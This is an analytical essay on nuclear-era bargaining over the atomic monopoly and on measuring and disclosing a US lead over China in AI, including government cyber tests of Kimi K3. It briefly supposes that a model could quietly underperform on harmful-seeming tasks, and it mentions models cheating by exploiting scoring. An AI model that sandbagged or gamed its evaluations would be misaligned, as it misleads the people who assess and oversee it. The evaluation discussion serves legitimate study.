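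The letter's editors think that Beria may well have told Stalin all this before Stalin left for Potsdam, though they have not found the original. They also quote a 1958 conversation in which James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, said that the hint was deliberately vague because he had feared that a fuller account would bring the Soviet Union into the Pacific war sooner. So the Americans sent a weak signal to Stalin, who probably understood it, and then took his calm for ignorance. A rival can believe in a lead and have good reason to hide that belief. In a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, Gordin said that each side in this period faced the constant problem of guessing what the other knew about what it knew.

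### What changed in Moscow after Hiroshima

Gordin says the Soviet Union started work on a bomb in 1940, again in 1943, and in earnest in August 1945, when Stalin launched a crash programme. Soviet physicists now knew that a bomb could be built, which the Americans had not been sure of until about 1943. They also knew that the United States had used the bomb twice on a country that had none. Gordin found almost no moral doubt about arming Stalin in the physicists' later letters and memoirs. They wrote about deterrence. They had lived through the destruction of most of the major Soviet cities and dreaded seeing it happen again. All of these recollections date from after Stalin's death, so some of the reasoning may be hindsight.

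Espionage helped the programme, though Gordin thinks people tend to exaggerate how much. Soviet agents collected about a thousand pages of useful material from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, separately provided the most valuable information. They reported that the simplest design, which fires one lump of uranium into another, would not work with plutonium, and that explosives had to squeeze the plutonium inwards from all sides. Beria suspected disinformation, so he made parallel laboratories check the material repeatedly. He let so few people see it that many Soviet physicists learned only in the late 1980s how much the spies had contributed.

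The United States published much of the rest itself in the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked, released on 12 August 1945. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and define what people could safely discuss. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the Soviet secret police translated the report and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the American reactors. Groves cut the passage from the second edition, so Soviet readers who compared the two could see what he had wanted to hide.

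Information about the size of the arsenal also leaked. In September 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Fuchs reported how fast the United States was producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Anyone who combined this with Merkulov's letter could have worked out roughly how few bombs the Americans were able to make. American war planners were much less accurate, assuming 196 bombs in a January 1946 plan when the country had about seven. Stalin may not have trusted the spies' figures, but Soviet officials may have known more about the American stockpile than most officials in Washington did.

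The monopoly gave the United States little leverage. Soviet commanders had planned to land on the Japanese island of Hokkaido on 24 August, eighteen days after Hiroshima, but Stalin called it off. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, argues that the bomb was not the reason, and that its implicit threat made cooperation between the two powers less likely. Byrnes began as a hawk on atomic policy, but by the end of 1945 he had noticed that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets, and he came round to a cooperative approach. At a conference in Moscow that December, Stalin did agree to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy, though agreeing to talk about control committed him to very little.

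### The tests at Bikini

In July 1946 the United States set off two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The main purpose was to find out what atomic bombs do to warships, since the Navy feared the new weapon would make it look obsolete. The National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* calls the foreign officials who watched "somewhat of an afterthought", but Washington invited every member of the UN commission to send observers, and Truman delayed the first test from May to July because of the talks on international control. Some of his advisers expected the tests to help those talks. James Conant, a senior wartime science official, thought the Russians more likely to accept controls "if we keep our strength and continue to produce atomic bombs" (National Security Archive, 2016).

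The first test was a poor show of strength. The bomb missed its target by several thousand feet and sank five of more than ninety ships. Reporters watching from 20 miles away treated it as virtually a dud, the kind of embarrassment Stimson had feared in 1945. A few weeks later, a military evaluation board concluded that the radiation would have killed everybody on ships within a mile of the explosion, but it put this finding, the most frightening result of the test, in a top-secret report. The second bomb exploded underwater, threw up a column of a million tons of water, and left ships so radioactive that inspectors still could not safely board those near the centre four days later. The two tests used about a fifth of the American arsenal, according to Wellerstein (2016), in *Operation Crossroads at 70*.

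The two official Soviet observers were Semyon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet project, and Mikhail Meshcheryakov, a physicist. At midnight on the day after the second test, Alexandrov sought out Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born American who ran shellfish research for the US government, and delivered a long tirade. Galtsoff wrote it down in his diary, and the National Security Archive's *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946) gives his account. Alexandrov thought the tests were a show meant only to frighten the Soviets. He said the first had been a flop and the second had sunk too few ships. He granted that the bomb was very powerful, but said America had shown it was not ready for atomic war. Galtsoff objected that the planners had meant to gather data without destroying too many ships, and Alexandrov did not reply.

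Galtsoff wondered whether this contempt was a bluff meant for Washington, because Alexandrov had talked politics with hardly anyone except two American government employees. According to Time, Alexandrov told reporters when the ship reached San Francisco that his country was preparing an atomic test and would very likely invite foreign observers. The next day he denied having said so. His outbursts are poor evidence of what the Soviet leadership thought, because he would have had good reason to deny that the tests had frightened Moscow even if they had.

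The other guests were not noticeably awed either. American notes in the National Security Archive describe one French observer as satisfied with the first test and another as "a little bored". The State Department sent film of the second test to Paris and Moscow. In Paris, where a peace conference was under way, about 150 minor delegates and military attachés watched it in silence. The Soviet government did not comment, but a Belgrade newspaper complained of atomic diplomacy.

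Meshcheryakov wrote a 110-page report on the tests, which Beria summarised for Stalin. The full text is not in the published Soviet documents. His experience at Bikini later helped qualify him to work on planning the first Soviet test. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that when that bomb went off in August 1949, Beria telephoned an observer whom the Americans had allowed to attend their tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

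### Two plans in opposite order

The American offer began as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer and other consultants wrote for the State Department. They thought inspections alone could not prevent a country from building bombs in secret, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mining operations and run every activity with military uses. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no one country would have them all.

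Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress liked, to present the plan. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies and demanded fixed punishments for violators, which no country could veto in the UN Security Council. According to OSTI, the original report had deliberately avoided discussing enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with another plan.

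| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up last, once the Authority can stop anyone else building them | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Supervision | The Authority runs dangerous activities and licenses or inspects the rest | A UN committee under the Security Council checks compliance |
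| Punishment | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws, and the veto stays |

Each plan asked the other side to give up its main advantage first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium and its factories while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. If the process then broke down, the Americans would have lost very little, so Zaidi and Dafoe describe the sequence as a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, saw at the time that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Secrecy about a weakness can be as valuable to the side that is behind as secrecy about methods is to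 the leader. Gromyko's plan had the same fault, because it would have disarmed the United States before anybody had checked what the Soviet Union was building.

Soviet diplomats knew that their plan looked weak on verification. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, uses Stalin's files to trace the argument. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that it seemed to oppose inspection in principle. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The Foreign Minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then suggested proposing permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council, and Stalin approved. But Molotov had just told the UN General Assembly that atomic bombs on one side might meet with atomic bombs on the other, "and perhaps something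 else".

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks dragged on, and in November 1948 the draft instructions for Soviet delegates still rejected quotas for atomic production unless they came with a ban on atomic weapons. The American stockpile had grown about fivefold in the meantime, but the growth was secret, so the Soviet position does not show how Moscow would have reacted to proof of it.

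### Why Moscow refused

Inspection posed a military danger to the Soviet Union. In the late 1940s American planners had great difficulty choosing targets there because they knew so little about the country, and a survey of its uranium and atomic plants would have helped them. Several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviets had a bomb, and in 1949 the military writer George Eliot publicly proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman had no such plan, but Stalin could not be sure of that. Zaidi and Dafoe see this as a general obstacle to arms control, since inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Stalin approved inspection bodies in November 1946, but this is weak evidence that he was willing to take that risk, because they would have answered to a council in which he had a veto.

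Moscow also expected whoever controlled the inspectors to be hostile. Skobeltsyn thought that any international authority would probably be American in practice, and the vote of ten to none suggests that his concern was reasonable. The veto mattered less than both delegations thought, because if a country had broken the treaty and started building bombs, the others could have gone to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch made such a public issue of the veto that it was hard for him to back down.

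Stalin may have expected to catch up. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains the refusal partly by saying that he was close to having his own bomb. That overstates the Soviet project's progress in 1946, when its engineers were still struggling to build a first experimental reactor and the first bomb test was more than two and a half years away. But Stalin did not need to be close to refuse, as long as he expected to succeed eventually. Many American officials believed that the monopoly would last for many years and so saw little reason to make large concessions. Both governments agreed that the United States was ahead, but their disagreement about how long its lead would last still moved their positions further apart.

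Stalin also seems to have doubted that a few bombs could win a war. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects and thought larger conventional forces could compensate for it. This view was reasonable. In November 1945 American intelligence officers expected the Soviets to have far more men in any war in Europe, and in 1949 senior American admirals told Congress that an atomic air offensive could not defeat the Soviet Union. If he thought the American arsenal was small, an honest count from Washington would have confirmed it.

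Historians weigh these motives differently. Holloway emphasises Stalin's decision of August 1945. Stalin wanted a bomb and wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the Baruch Plan and offer a coherent alternative, whether or not he thought agreement possible. Holloway quotes Gromyko, who judged forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building the bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

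Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko give the bomb a larger role. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book, Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the new weapon against Russia and defeat socialism. This is in tension with Zaidi and Dafoe's description of a calm Stalin, which draws partly on the same book. Perhaps he expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb but did not expect it to decide a war. Craig and Radchenko also put more of the blame on American politics. Times Higher Education's review of their book, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, finds persuasive their argument that news of Soviet atomic spying made it "political suicide" for Truman to trust Moscow with any part of the monopoly, and that the Baruch Plan could only fail. Gordin focuses more on how little either side could know. He thinks the plan's basic idea of controlling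 uranium was sound, because controlling information does not work.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the talks' failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough, or nearly enough, to produce it. They write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and they doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the talks. They suggest that very different circumstances might have, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal power between the two countries, which would have made a balanced bargain easier to find. If they are right about equal power, the American lead was itself one of the obstacles to agreement.

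### How far one case goes

Doubt that the bomb existed did not stand in the way of an agreement in 1946. Proving how many bombs they had would probably have made the Americans look weaker. Proof of good intentions might have mattered more, but the United States would have had to give up something valuable early, and Baruch's plan left that until the end. The plan also offered Stalin little that he wanted, and his government expected to build its own bomb in a few years, so it had no obvious reason to prefer the plan to no agreement. His refusal therefore does not show how he would have answered a more generous offer from an equally strong United States.

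The American reaction to the first Soviet test is a partial second case of clear proof of a rival's strength leading to a faster race. Truman announced the test on 23 September 1949, having learned of it from radioactive dust over the Pacific, and within about four months he had ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. But Gordin told the Carnegie Council that the test mostly gave a new argument to people such as the physicist Edward Teller, who had wanted the weapon for years. Hiroshima may have had a similar effect on a Soviet government that already had a small bomb project and little trust in its wartime allies.

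Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. Fear of inspection, distrust of the Western majority, confidence in catching up and doubt that the bomb was decisive were all reasons for Stalin to refuse, and he never received an offer that removed only one of them.

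## How to measure an AI lead

In 1946 the few American officials who knew how many bombs their country had could only guess how far the Soviet project had progressed. A government that is ahead in AI can learn more about its rival, because companies in both countries sell access to their models and anyone can test them. Even so, recent estimates of how far China trails the United States range from about three months to about seven. There is little disagreement about the facts behind these estimates, but they come from different tests of different skills.

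To get a reliable figure, a government has to choose the capability that matters and the models to compare, elicit each model's full performance, express the difference in a unit, and state the margin of error. Any of these steps can change the result by months.

### Choosing the capability and the models

In the bargaining models, a rival accepts limits because it expects to do badly in a contest. The leader should therefore measure the abilities that would decide the contest, which might be breaking into computer networks, designing weapons or speeding up AI research. Some of these abilities are hard to compare, because a test that every model fails can't show who is ahead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff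 judged none of the results useful.

For some capabilities, the size of a lead matters less than whether the rival has crossed a threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could attack the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even with a much better model, the American government would still have to worry about those attacks.

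Most published comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which stay on their developers' computers. This roughly approximates a comparison between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But it leaves out China's closed models and everything that companies or governments on either side have not released.

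The measured lead also depends on which dates are used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a public closed model had matched or beaten its score. By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. On 3 December the same model was 93 days behind. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and drops when the rival releases a better model, so two officials can honestly give figures that differ by a month. Moonshot had also been selling access to the model since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Counting from that date reduces the lag at release from 64 days to 52.

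### Getting the most out of each model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes what careful elicitation involves. The testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. They use a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, and check whether it ran out of its allowance of text or cheated by exploiting the scoring. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

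Even such careful work can miss an ability. GLM-5.3 had broken into Firefox, but Epoch's researchers could not get it to break into Chrome. They thought better prompting might be enough.

A leader will probably get better performance out of its own models than out of its rival's, because its engineers know them well. This makes the lead look longer than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Chinese and American models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

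A fair comparison also needs a common budget, but people can reasonably disagree about whether that means the same amount of text or the same amount of money. AISI gave each model the same limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each attempt at a long task. At list prices, that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, so a tester could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

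More training can also change a model's test results. AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the checkpoint completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. AISI had to revise its estimate of the best available ability even though no new model had come out.

### How the yardsticks work

Individual tests go out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis, for instance, divides its history of open and closed models into eras, each with its own benchmarks. A composite index avoids this problem by combining many tests. In the simplest version, every model has an ability score and every task has a difficulty score, and a computer adjusts all the scores together until they best fit the results. The index can then compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both.

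The American and British governments' testers use a scale of this kind in UK AISI / CAISI (2026), their joint assessment of a Chinese model called Kimi K3. Every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If a is the model's ability and d the task's difficulty, its chance of success in the simplest version is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

When a equals d, the model succeeds half the time, and when a is 400 points higher than d, it succeeds 91% of the time. Points on such a scale mean little to a minister, so analysts usually convert the lead into months by finding how long ago the leader's models first reached the rival's current score.

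A time horizon measures ability in hours of human work instead. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t for the length of the task and h for the time horizon, the curve has the form

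P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. This doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

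METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratio between two sides' horizons is still sound if tidy tasks inflate both by the same factor, but nobody has shown that they do.

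Analysts can compare countries' computing power instead of their models. They estimate how many AI chips of each type a country has received, multiply each number by that chip's speed, and add up the results. Bogaart and her colleagues report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each country's total grew at that rate, the United States had China's present total a little over two years ago.

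Two years is far longer than any estimate of the lag between models, partly because developers also use chips to serve customers and can make up for a shortage with better methods or by renting chips abroad. Raw speed is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, so Epoch has built a separate index to measure that. Compute is probably more useful for predicting whether a lead will grow, since the side with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of its models.

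### Three months or seven

Raschka's figures come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Epoch AI found on its own general index that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag using a version of the index limited to cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. In October, Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, also put China about six months behind.

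AISI's results show that the lag can vary even within cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, and on simulated networks where a model had to carry out a long attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched four-month-old American models on the short tasks, but on a long attack it got only as far as a model nearly seven months old. AISI considers the long-attack comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

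| Yardstick | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| General index (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

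The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models trained them, deliberately or not, on material similar to the public questions. If that is still true, public tests understate the lag. Mantell and Stewart describe a similar pattern in Epoch's attempt to automate 11 of its own work tasks, where open-weight models struggled even with well-defined jobs.

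Months and points can also give different impressions of the same gap. On 3 December the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index that Raschka used, against 337 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Closed models had taken 84 days to get from 323 to 337, then gained another 31 points in the 69 days before Fable 5.2's release. At the earlier pace, those 31 points would have taken about six months. Closed models had reached Kimi's score three months earlier, but Moonshot might need more or less than three months to reach 368, depending on whether its progress speeds up too.

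### The government tests of Kimi K3

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is the most direct official comparison of Chinese and American models. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, and AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published preliminary results on the model's hacking ability a week later.

One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a vulnerability and has to turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for milestones, from reproducing a crash to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the target.

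The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Vulnerabilities that led to full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps of the network attack completed, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
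| Network attacks completed, out of 10 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the 76.2% average. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps of the network attack.

K3's failure to gain full control even once is the clearest sign of a gap. If K3 could gain full control with one such vulnerability in ten, it would have only about a 1% chance of failing on all 41. The number of completed network attacks is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an April model, completed three out of ten in AISI's testing. But a model that succeeds 30% of the time would complete one or none in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that K3 was more than three months behind.

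The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide their abilities, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which made the comparison fairer. But the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone, which measures skill with one component of one browser. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's single success showed that it could attack a small, weakly defended network when given a way in, but the networks a government would worry about most are considerably harder targets.

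The gap looked much smaller on coding. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it reported a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. An official who had seen only this test would have thought the two countries were nearly level.

### Turning months into length of task

A government can't tell from a lag in months alone how much more the leader's models can do. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) found that some AI capabilities were still improving exponentially, which makes it possible to convert a lag into a difference in capability. Suppose that time horizons double every 3.6 months and that the leader's best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. If the rival follows the same path L months later, the leader's time horizon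 is 2^(L/3.6) times the rival's.

| Lag | Leader's time horizon divided by rival's | Rival's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 7 months | 3.9 | 7 hours |

The capability gap that a given lag represents depends heavily on the doubling time. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was around seven months, according to METR (2026). At that rate, a six-month lag would be a factor of only 1.8, the same as a three-month lag in the table. When progress speeds up, a rival can stay six months behind and still fall further behind in what its models can do.

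The conversion assumes that the rival is on the same path. If the rival has fewer chips and improves more slowly, the ratio will grow. The conversion also assumes that a lag found with one kind of test carries over to METR's mostly software tasks, which is doubtful for the six- or seven-month lag in cybersecurity. Finally, it treats every doubling as equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity lies between 2 and 30 minutes, so it probably matters little for today's best models.

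Ratios between time horizons are more reliable than the horizons in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. With a 10% error, horizons would grow by a factor of between about 2.9 and 3.6 in six months. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62. Such an error would affect both sides' models, so much of it would cancel when one horizon is divided by the other.

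### Where the measurement goes wrong

Tests stop being informative once the leader's models pass nearly all of them. Epoch used the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to test how well models handle long, complex tasks. At the basic difficulty, the best models win more than 90% of their games, so further improvement hardly shows. Mantell and Stewart report that at the hardest difficulty, two OpenAI models win 17% and 20% of their games, and the other models tested win almost none.

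METR had the same trouble with its time horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A rival with a measured horizon of six hours could have been level or far behind. METR had few very long tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that lasted eight hours or more. It later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and added longer tasks in November. A leader that wants to measure its lead has to keep making harder tests, and these take longer to make as the tasks get longer.

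It should also state the error in a form that a negotiator can use. Epoch now gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169 on its general index in October, but Epoch put the chance that Astra was more capable at 72%. It put the chance that Astra was more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166, at 99%. These probabilities cover only the errors that Epoch's statistical model includes, so they do not account for a badly chosen test or an AI model that nobody has seen.

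Unreleased models can make the true lead larger or smaller than the public lead. The true lead is the public lead, plus how far the leader's private models are ahead of its public ones, minus how far the rival's private models are ahead of its public ones. If the public lead is three months, the leader's private models are three months ahead of its public ones, and the rival's are one month ahead, then the true lead is five months. Outsiders can rarely determine these numbers. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

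A rival can raise its scores by training on answers from the leader's models (distillation). If much of its progress comes from this copying, it will stay close behind while it has access to those models and may fall back without it. After American companies strengthened their defences against copying, Chinese developers went more than two months without a flagship model, which some people took as proof that they depended on copying. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, answers that K3.1 Pro improved despite the defences, and cites Moonshot's statement that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. This counts against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, but it doesn't show how much is, because Moonshot could have kept earlier answers and outsiders don't know how well the defences worked.

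The Decoder suggested that copying might also explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other things. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so there would be fewer good answers to copy. If so, a general index would make the rival look closer than it is in areas where the leader's models refuse to help.

Developers sometimes lower a model's abilities on purpose. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. Anyone who tests the public version is therefore likely to underestimate what Moonshot can do, and so to overestimate the American lead in hacking.

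The leader's own models may also perform below their ability without anyone intending it. For instance, a model trained to avoid causing harm might do poor work on tasks that resemble harmful ones instead of openly refusing them.

A government that asks such a model to demonstrate an attack on a foreign network might well get less than the model's best work and conclude that its own lead is small. Testers can present the same task in several ways and compare the scores, or train the model further on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps. Neither check would catch a model that underperforms consistently however the task is presented and keeps doing so after the extra training.

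### What the rival already knows

To work out its lead, a leader needs to know how capable both sides' models are. The rival needs to learn only the leader's capabilities, because it already knows what its own unreleased models can do, how many chips it has, and how much of its progress came from copying. It can also buy access to the leader's public models and test them on its own secret tasks. But it cannot see how good the leader's private models are or how quickly they are improving.

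A leader may therefore do better to state what its models can do than how far ahead they are. Suppose Washington claims a six-month lead based on public models, while Beijing has an unreleased model two months ahead of anything it has published. Beijing will see that the claim understates China's progress and may take the rest of it less seriously. If Washington instead states the rate at which its best model completes certain tasks and the computing power it uses, Beijing can compare those figures with its own results and work out the gap. Washington still needs its own estimate of the gap to judge whether proving it would make a deal more likely.

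## What to reveal and what to keep secret

Once a leader has measured its lead, it has to decide how much of the evidence to show. Evidence strong enough to persuade the rival may also help the rival defend itself or catch up. Military planners have long had the same problem with secret weapons. An AI leader can learn from their record, although weapons change much more slowly than AI models.

### The trouble with hidden strength

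*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long 2020) examines when states reveal clandestine capabilities in peacetime. Revealing a capability may impress a rival that would otherwise leave it out of its estimate of the balance of power. The rival then starts working to counter the capability.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if America attacks, but hasn't told anyone. Revealing the machine would not have made it less effective. But if the leader in AI revealed a way to disable a rival's missiles through flaws in their software, the rival could repair the flaws. The leader could announce the capability without showing it, but the rival would probably assume the leader was bluffing.

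Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, warned the US Air Force that the more successfully it hid its best weapons, the more the Soviets might overrate their chances in a war. An AI leader that keeps its strongest models private has a similar problem, because a rival that has seen only the public models will overestimate its chances in a contest and hold out for better terms.

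A strong state may still have a reason to look weak. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that such a state wants to look strong while bargaining, but if war comes anyway, it can gain from surprising an enemy that thought it weak. A state that leads in AI and doubts that talks will succeed may therefore keep its best evidence secret, so a rival can't safely take silence as a sign that the state has nothing to show.

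### Uniqueness and the rival's response

Green and Long think the choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends mainly on whether its owner has other ways of doing the same job, and on how well the rival could respond if it found out.

| | Rival could respond quickly | Rival could respond only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's only way of doing the job | Keep it secret | Depends on how long a fix would take |
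| One of several ways of doing the job | Depends on how much the owner would miss it | Reveal it |

One of their examples of a capability to hide is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with the systems Soviet leaders used to control their forces, including nuclear ones. It might have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily once they knew about them. At the other extreme, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic in 1983 to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had plenty of other ways to listen to Soviet communications, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their systems.

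As a rough model, suppose that a capability is worth V in a conflict, that other capabilities could replace all but a share u of that value, and that the rival would counter it in time with probability r if it were revealed. Revealing it then loses urV on average, so it is worthwhile if the political gain is larger. Let V be 10. If the capability is a way into the rival's networks that is hard to replace and that the rival would very probably close, u and r might both be 0.9, and the loss is 8.1. If the leader's model has instead found a hundred equally useful ways in, u falls to about 0.01, and revealing one of them loses about 0.09.

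The better a model is at finding flaws, the less its owner loses by revealing one, and revealing one is decent evidence that the model can find others. The owner could lose more than this suggests if the flaws are similar, because the rival's engineers may see one and look for the rest.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

Green and Long test their argument on the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the United States could track many of them, and few other sources could give it such good warning that Moscow was preparing for a major war. American officials also expected that the Soviets could respond fairly easily. They kept the capability very secret until a spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy revealed it to Moscow.

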